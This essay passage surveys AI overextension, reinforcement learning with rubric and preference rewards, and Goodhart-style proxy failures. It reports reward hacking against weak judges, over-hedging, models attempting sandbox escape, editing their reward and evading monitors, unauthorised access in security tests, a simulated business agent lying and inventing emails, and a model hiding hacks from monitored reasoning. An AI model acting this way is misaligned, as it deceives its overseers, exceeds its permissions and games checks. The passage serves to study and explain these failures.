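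In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. The AI was GPT-4, then the most capable model available. After the consultants completed a first task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

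In one half of the experiment, 385 consultants developed a new product through 18 creative, analytical and writing tasks. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced much better work. The other 373 consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen this task to lie outside GPT-4's abilities, although it was also typical of the consultants' work. The results were:

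| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI were wrong more often, but they finished sooner and their answers seemed more coherent. A manager who looked only at speed and presentation would have preferred the group with the most wrong answers. The firm promotes largely on strict performance appraisals, so a consultant who declined to use AI might well have worried about falling behind. The experiment did not test this directly, because the researchers decided who could use AI. The overview may not have reduced accuracy, because with only about 120 people per group, the drop from 71% to 60% could be chance.

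This was a single task, chosen because the model would fail at it, so the result does not show how often consultants encountered such tasks. It is also weak evidence of what AI can do now. The more lasting finding is that highly trained people doing familiar work did not notice that they had moved to a task the tool was not useful for.

### Whether users can find the border

More recent studies suggest that people can learn where AI fails if they find out soon enough that an answer was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people thirty hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the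 wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful chatbots 67% of the time and on the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong chatbots persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right ones 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants' trust usually began high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

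This is a severe test, because the chatbots were wrong on purpose and people got only 47% of the questions right in a trial run. But people also struggle with unintended mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Seeing the model's two best answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The imbalance between right and wrong cases did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

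People react to mistakes they can see, but perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people a diagram-making AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. They handed over more decisions to the AI when they believed it was more accurate.

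Asking the AI to help find the limits of its competence has only partly worked. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Most did better than chance, but all were overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through a long task. Explanations can also mislead people. In one study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate.

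Overextension could increase even as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people who have seen a model answer one question predict whether it will answer others correctly. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. A plausible reason is that an impressive answer to a hard question makes people trust the model with questions that only look easier. Models have changed a great deal since then, and people's expectations may have too.

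### Blaming too little power

Even when people notice a failure, they may misunderstand its cause. Carissimo and Korecki (2023) argue in *Limits of Optimization* that engineers often blame a failed optimisation on its size and expect a bigger, more powerful method to succeed. They describe three limits that may have nothing to do with size.

The object limit is that an optimiser searches a model of part of the world, and the model may be bad. The objective limit is that somebody has to choose the objective, and optimisation cannot determine what they should value. The process limit is that optimising can change the thing being optimised. For example, the SAT, an American university admissions test, is meant to identify the best students, but it also leads students to practise for the test or cheat.

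More computing power might well improve a poor model of traffic, but it can't settle what the city's priorities should be, and putting more weight on the SAT would probably encourage more cramming. Users can't see these problems from the calculation, because the program returns a best option whether or not the model is any good. Carissimo and Korecki point out that people go on optimising inaccurate models of social systems, such as models of what website visitors will click on, because the mathematics still works.

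Carissimo and Korecki offer little evidence of how common the belief that more power helps is. In AI, that belief has often been right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the abilities of language models have grown rapidly with their size and computing power. One of Carissimo and Korecki's examples also partly supports the belief. A robot that learns to walk by increasing the distance it covers may learn to fall forward, because falling gains some distance immediately, while bending its legs gains none. But a good walk covers more distance than any fall, so a wider search could find it.

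A developer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the search is too weak or the objective is wrong, because a more powerful optimiser raises the score in both cases.

### When spreading is exploration

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who built computer models of the mind, cited Kaplan's law in 1963 but drew largely the opposite lesson from it. He wrote that the computer program might be the current hammer, but people had to try it, since nobody could decide by reasoning alone whether it would be useful.

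The history of optimisation mostly supports trying a successful method on new tasks. The Ideas Letter, which is critical of the spread of optimisation into social life, lists optimisation's successes in designing aircraft, wind turbines and electronic circuits, and in running factories and supply chains. Confining Dantzig's method to military planning would have avoided his strange diet, but it would also have lost all of the method's industrial uses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that AI users cannot see in advance where a model is reliable, so how much they gain depends on whether they can find those areas.

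Suppose the city with the route program tries it on ten new tasks, at $5,000 each. It works well on two, and each success is worth $60,000. If the city drops the eight failures at once, it comes out $70,000 ahead. If nobody notices the failures and each does $20,000 of damage in the first year, the city loses $90,000 overall.

When a method is easy to try on new tasks, people explore usefully as long as it is also easy to abandon and any damage shows up in somebody's accounts. Using a method out of habit is also fairly harmless if something outside the method tests the result. A refiner who uses linear programming out of habit will find out from laboratory tests if the gasoline is bad, but an analyst who has defined a school's quality as its test scores has no outside test of the result.

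Garbage-can decisions might spread a method to uses no planner would have considered, but the people who could learn from the outcome may have moved on by then. Competition eliminates bad uses when customers can see the real results. If customers see only speed and polish, even someone who notices that the method is failing cannot drop it without falling behind competitors. The belief that more power will help is the hardest to reconcile with exploration, because people who hold it treat a failed trial as a reason to run a bigger one.

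## Reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. It has brought rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI developers are now extending it to tasks such as writing legal memos and answering medical questions. No program can reliably check how well a model does these tasks, so developers use some other grade instead and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

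### How training on checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, starts from a model that already writes fluent text. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a problem that has an automatic check, such as a maths question with a known answer or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. Have the model write several answers. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
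3. Run the check on each answer, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Adjust the model slightly, so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones and less likely to write answers like the rest.

A common version of the last step, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These numbers determine how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

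Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can find methods its developers would not have thought of. But a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected output earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, points out that a pass-or-fail reward also carries no information about how good the reasoning was. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

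### Wei's verifier's law

Some tasks suit this method much better than others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposed that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Wei lists five conditions: everyone should agree on what a good solution is, checking one should take seconds, many should be checkable at once, the result of the check should track real quality closely, and solutions should be easy to rank from better to worse.

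Wei did not rate the three tasks below, but his conditions separate them fairly clearly.

| Condition | Proof checked by computer | Legal memo | Advice on a life decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | Partly: lawyers agree about a wrong citation, less so about strategy | No: it depends on the person's values |
| Fast check | Usually | No: a lawyer has to read it | No: results take years |
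| Many checks at once | Yes | Only if a model does the grading | No |
| Low noise | Yes, if the formal statement says what people meant | Partly | No: luck affects the outcome |
| Easy ranking | Only pass or fail, but averages over many problems help | Roughly | Hardly |

Developers turn to automatic graders because expert grading, as with the memo, is slow and expensive. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 legal questions with eight memos each, and a lawyer who charges $200 an hour needs half an hour per memo. Grading every memo once would take 40,000 hours and cost $8 million. For advice on a life decision, no amount of money would buy a reliable grade, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Wei's example of a claim that is easy to make and slow to check is that a diet of only bison and broccoli is healthy.

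Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, a benchmark that failed his first four conditions would struggle to become popular. There would therefore be few figures on hard-to-verify tasks whether or not AI was improving at them. His explanation of the mechanism is more convincing. A fast, accurate check lets developers make many well-informed adjustments to a model.

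People can also make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests saves a programmer from reading every line of code. Developers can therefore extend the intended domain of RLVR by building better checks, but they are using the method outside that domain if they settle for a poor check because it is convenient.

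In some cases the score almost perfectly matches the goal. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones. The score is the size of the outer hexagon, which is what the mathematicians want to reduce. The method doesn't need to work on other problems, because this is the one they want solved.

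### Three substitutes for a check

One substitute is a reference answer, a good answer that an expert writes in advance. A program or another model then grades each new answer by how well it agrees with the reference. This works well when there is one right answer that people can phrase in many ways, such as a diagnosis, but less well for a legal memo. A memo may lose marks for differing from the expert's even if its argument is better, and a memo that cites an invented case may still score well if it reaches the expert's conclusion.

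A rubric replaces the single correct answer to a question with a list of criteria. A model, usually called the verifier or judge, decides whether an answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn these decisions into a reward. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is the total weight of the desirable properties present and the undesirable ones absent, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

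Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 |
| Names an alternative painkiller | 2 |
| Encourages exceeding the maximum dose | −5 |

An answer that gives the warning, suggests a pharmacist and avoids the dosing mistake scores (5 + 3 + 5) / 15, or about 0.87. If the model adds an alternative painkiller and a false claim that grapefruit juice prevents the problem, the score rises to 1.0. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, but no criterion covers the false claim. Judges also make mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases towards sycophancy, self-praise and long-windedness among the judge weaknesses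 that models learn to exploit.

The third substitute is a learned model of human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose. The model's prediction then serves as the reward. This method, which Christiano helped to invent, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It can go wrong because people prefer a worse answer, perhaps one that flatters them, or because the reward model predicts their preferences badly.

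Ameisen, Batson and colleagues taught a language model about errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them, to test whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective. The experiment shows that a model can learn such an objective, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted it on purpose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that hard optimisation against a fixed reward model can itself lead to reward hacking, and explains why rubrics face the same danger.

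### When the grade rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed an experiment that separates a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Within each field, they changed only the judge, using the weak GPT-4o-mini for one run and the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B for another.

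A panel of three leading models from different companies, which had no part in the training, then graded the answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
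|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only about one in ten of GPT-4o-mini's medical judgements credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. By the end, the whole panel rejected almost two-thirds of the new credits. The judge stayed the same, but training steered the model towards answers that the judge marked wrongly, much as Dantzig's program found the faulty entry for vinegar among more than 500 foods. A judge's average accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform as a reward.

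The mistakes were fairly simple. Some criteria had two requirements, and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. In other cases it credited a claim that the answer only hinted at, or accepted an answer that was on topic but did not make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, though the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical runs with models two and four times as large, false credits grew at about the same rate.

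Developers who watched only the training grade would have had no reason to stop, because it kept rising until the end of the weak-judge runs or very near it, while the panel's grade peaked around the middle. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's grade.

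This gives developers an easy way to find when a weak judge stops being useful. However, it only detects when the model stops improving by the rubric's standards, which can be incomplete.

To test the rubrics themselves, the researchers looked at the medical run with the strong judge. When panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

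| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Similarly, Dantzig's diet had no limit on salt. Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation a correlation because they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see if the problem disappeared.

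Another reason for caution is that the panel members are models, which may share blind spots or penalise long answers more than patients would, although they agree with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once. Still, the same three models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, which is hard to explain if the rubric captured their standard for a good answer.

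### Where the extension has worked

Training with the strong judge did improve the model by one outside measure. HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not use for training, is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. It met more of the physicians' criteria than the original model, but judges without a rubric still preferred the original.

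The science run with the strong judge came closest to success by both standards. Overall quality fell by only 0.31 points, compared with 1.65 with the weak judge. But the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric, so the rubric was incomplete even with a better judge.

Mixing checkable and uncheckable tasks may help too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination beat either kind of reward alone. Rubrics can also improve training on checkable tasks by distinguishing good reasoning from bad among correct answers. Much less depends on the rubric in this case, because the automatic check has already ruled out the wrong answers.

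Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that a model cannot rely on one template that satisfies the whole list. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check whatever they can and shows the judge only the evidence it needs for each criterion. Neither method would add a criterion missing from the rubric, such as one about grapefruit juice.

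### Reward hacking at the leading laboratories

Reward hacking is also a problem on tasks with automatic checks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used one model to read another model's written reasoning as it worked on programming tasks. This could reveal reward hacking far better than watching only the model's actions and output. GPT-4o was an effective monitor even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

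In February 2026, Anthropic had to return its model Mythos Preview to a version from three days earlier in training and change the training tasks, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). The model had begun writing comments to an imagined reviewer, even on tasks that had none. It had also learned to add too many warnings and qualifications, because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave higher scores to answers that contained them. The honesty reward is a good example of overextension, since honesty can't be checked automatically and caveats are easy to count.

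That spring, Anthropic was also creating training tasks faster than it could inspect them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. Its review found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) lists reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors among these problems. So even when each answer is easy to check, someone has to verify that the checks themselves work, which is much harder to automate.

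To test how bad tasks affect a model, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of them. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment, attack outside systems, change its own reward function and avoid safety monitoring. ITmedia reports that neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparably dangerous behaviour. Because Anthropic trained one model on many bad tasks, the experiment shows more about what heavy exposure can cause than about what normal training does.

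According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the model behaved no worse than usual on requests that had nothing to do with grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but an agent that works for long periods may meet many tasks that look like tests.

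Anthropic connected this research with real incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses four cases from cybersecurity tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to computer systems or took other unauthorised actions on the internet. The company blames poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It also said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also pointed to its own training tasks as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026).

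Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed the same tendency when Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, had it run a simulated vending-machine company and ranked it by its final bank balance. iXBT's *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) reports that Argon came third. The model invented confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused a refund for a faulty product after reasoning that paying would lower its score. This closely matches Christiano's prediction about companies that optimise for profit, though the simulated customers could not complain to a regulator or shop elsewhere.

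The newest models from some companies hack much less. The security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating they know how to detect.

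A low rate of cheating still adds up when agents work all day. An agent with 50 independent opportunities to cheat has about an 88% chance of cheating at least once if the rate is 4.1%, and about a 33% chance if the rate is 0.8%.

### Google's accidental penalty

Penalising reward hacking can go wrong. Google measured one way this happens after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a small training run, which did not contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) made the case public in October 2026.

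Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but anyone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

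A similar run supports Google's explanation. When the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The original penalty used mentions of hacks as a proxy for hacking, so the model could mention hacks less often and still use them.

The result matters because developers rely on models' written reasoning to catch hacks that automatic checks miss. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. He thinks such precautions have so far kept the reasoning useful, but that indirect pressure may be making it harder to monitor. Google uses what the monitors find to fix flaws in its training tasks, which at least leaves the model fewer to exploit.

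### Is the gap widening?

AI progress has been very fast on the tasks whose answers are easiest to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

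AI has also improved quickly at work that people judge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026.

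These numbers don't share a scale, and a famous open problem is far harder for people than a typical freelance job, so comparing them cannot show which kind of ability is growing faster. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is large, but the agent still fell short of the professional on most projects. The index does show that AI also improves on tasks where a program cannot check the answer.

The reason AI improved on the index is harder to establish. Training with rubrics and human preferences may have worked better for leading models than for the small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Alternatively, skills from programming and other checkable tasks may have carried over to freelance work, in which case the score is little evidence of how well substitute rewards work.

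Even in programming, a checkable test may cover only part of what users want. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* reports that some Google employees doubted whether Argon's excellent benchmark results reflected its real abilities, citing its uneven performance in building websites and apps. A program can test whether a button works, but it is worse at predicting whether visitors will find the page confusing.

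Freelance work is also easier to judge than many important tasks. The client provides a brief, receives a finished product and can usually decide quickly whether it is acceptable. Most freelance projects therefore fall among Christiano's easy-to-measure goals. Progress on the index is compatible with his claim that the gap is growing but does not confirm it.

A better test would follow the same piece of work for longer. For example, lawyers could grade an AI's contracts on delivery, and researchers could check several years later which ones had led to disputes. If successive models earned higher grades but their contracts caused just as many disputes, the gap would be widening in the way Christiano feared.

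## What strong optimisation does to values the objective omits

When clients grade a contract as soon as it is delivered, the grade leaves out any dispute that arises years later. The harm from such an omission depends on what an optimiser can gain by sacrificing what the grade omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which the harm has no limit.

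### The theorem and its conditions

In their model, a person gives a robot an objective and lets it change the world. The robot stands for any AI system. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, ..., s_L), one for each attribute the person values. The true value of the state, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

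The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes. The robot changes the state gradually and eventually maximises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the robot works, so their result applies to any optimisation method.

If the state eventually stops changing, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This may be tolerable if the lowest value is not too bad.

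For unlimited harm, the theorem requires that {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, the set of possible states worth at least u, is compact for every u. Roughly, a compact set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Then, however low someone sets u, and whichever attribute k the proxy omits, optimising the proxy eventually brings true value down to u or lower, as long as k's floor is low enough. The proof takes three steps:

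1. Among the possible states worth at least u, take the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Starting from that state, lower k slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy covers. If k's floor leaves room for this, the new state is possible. It scores higher, because the proxy does not depend on k.
3. The highest possible proxy score is therefore above the score of every state worth at least u. Once the robot gets past those scores, every state it can reach is worth less than u.

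The theorem also holds in reverse. If the set is not compact for some u, the robot can push some incomplete proxy as high as possible while true value keeps returning to at least u.

Compactness mostly rules out endless gains with only tolerable losses, and it usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of resource, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). The set is compact if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, U and C are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed per additional unit of each attribute never drop below some positive amount.

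How low the omitted values can fall matters just as much. A peer reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) gave a rough paraphrase of its theorem that makes the result less surprising: an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

A third condition is that C rises with every attribute, which means an omitted good always competes with the others for resources and never helps to produce them. Real goods often do help to produce each other. For example, a factory that maximises output has to maintain its machines even if its objective does not include maintenance. The theorem is therefore most worrying for goods that contribute nothing to the score.

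### A worked example

Suppose a hospital ward has 100 nursing hours a day. Its nurses spend x hours on treatment and y hours talking to patients, and the ward's true value is √x + √y. The hospital records only treatment, so its scheduling program maximises √x. At first, each activity gets 16 hours and the other 68 are idle. The program assigns the idle hours to treatment before it takes any from conversation.

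| Treatment (x) | Conversation (y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 50 | 16 | 7.07 | 11.07 |
| 84 | 16 | 9.17 | 13.17 |
| 96 | 4 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The proxy and the true value rise together until the idle hours run out. After that, the proxy gains another 0.8 points while the true value falls by 3.2. A schedule with 50 hours of each would have had the highest true value, 14.14.

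Even so, the ward ends up better off than it started, at 10 instead of 8. Conversation cannot fall below zero hours, and losing all of it does only limited harm. Suppose instead that true value is ln x + ln y, which describes goods that nobody can do without. True value then starts at 5.5, peaks at 7.2 and drops below its starting level once y falls under about 2.6 hours. It is about zero with 36 seconds of conversation a day, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero. The program still gains a tiny amount on its proxy by taking those last seconds.

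Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a content recommender. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The highest possible true value is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximising the proxy reduces diversity and well-being to zero and gives a true value of about 14.1. The loss is serious but limited, as with the square roots.

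### Two remedies in the same model

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any attribute its proxy omits, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. On the ward, the program would have to keep 16 hours of conversation and stop at 13.17, the highest value in the table. But the designer has to protect a large set of attributes without being able to list them. If the hospital could name everything it wanted to keep, it could have put those things in the objective.

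The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain on its proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise the proxy.

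With an efficient robot, the person should choose a proxy consisting of the most sensitive attributes, those that currently add the most value per unit of resource. True value then rises as long as the state stays close to where it was when the person chose. When 84 hours go to treatment and 16 to conversation, another hour of conversation is worth more than twice as much as another hour of treatment, so the hospital should change the proxy to √y and stop optimising it when the hours are equal. If the hospital checks too late and conversation has reached 84 hours, true value is back to 13.17.

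So the robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must not interfere with their ability to correct it. Both conditions held when Dantzig revised his diet overnight. People can combine the two remedies by pairing the most and least sensitive attributes in each new proxy and holding the rest fixed. The process then converges on the best possible state. NeurIPS reviewers questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The same question applies to the remedies, since they assume that the person knows how sensitive each attribute is.

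### Four ways a measure can fail

An omitted value is only one reason why a proxy fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, examine the four mechanisms behind the law more closely:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The applicant with the best test score is usually less able than the score suggests |
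| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | A gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design limit, so it underestimates storm damage |
| Causal | The user's own intervention changes the relationship | A company builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Other people with different aims exploit the measure | Officials pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras (a story that may not be true) |

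Regressional failure also happens inside the intended domain, and no imperfect measure avoids it. It is fairly mild if the errors are normally distributed. Suppose ability and luck vary equally among applicants. Someone who scores 20 points above average is then about 10 points above average in ability, so hiring top scorers still helps. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for the expected shortfall.

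Extremal failure is the clearest case of leaving the intended domain. It can happen because a rule that was only approximately right inside the domain becomes badly wrong outside it, as with Dantzig's assumption that the second pound of bran was as good as the first spoonful. It can also happen because the world works differently outside the domain. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.

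Causal and adversarial failures involve leaving the domain if the designer meant the measure only to describe the world. The windmill company may have understood perfectly how wind speed varied between sites, but it used a fact about undisturbed wind to plan something that would disturb it. Similarly, police officers have little reason to misreport crime until their promotion depends on the figures. A designer can include such reactions in the intended domain, but then has to test the measure with people who are trying to manipulate it.

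### Over-optimisation in measured curves

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested how far a developer can optimise against a learned model of human preferences before answers get worse. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Then they optimised language models against these proxies.

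They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each had changed the model's answers by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true score followed these curves:

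- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both curves, α determines how quickly answers improve at first, and β determines how much the proxy's faults worsen them later. The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

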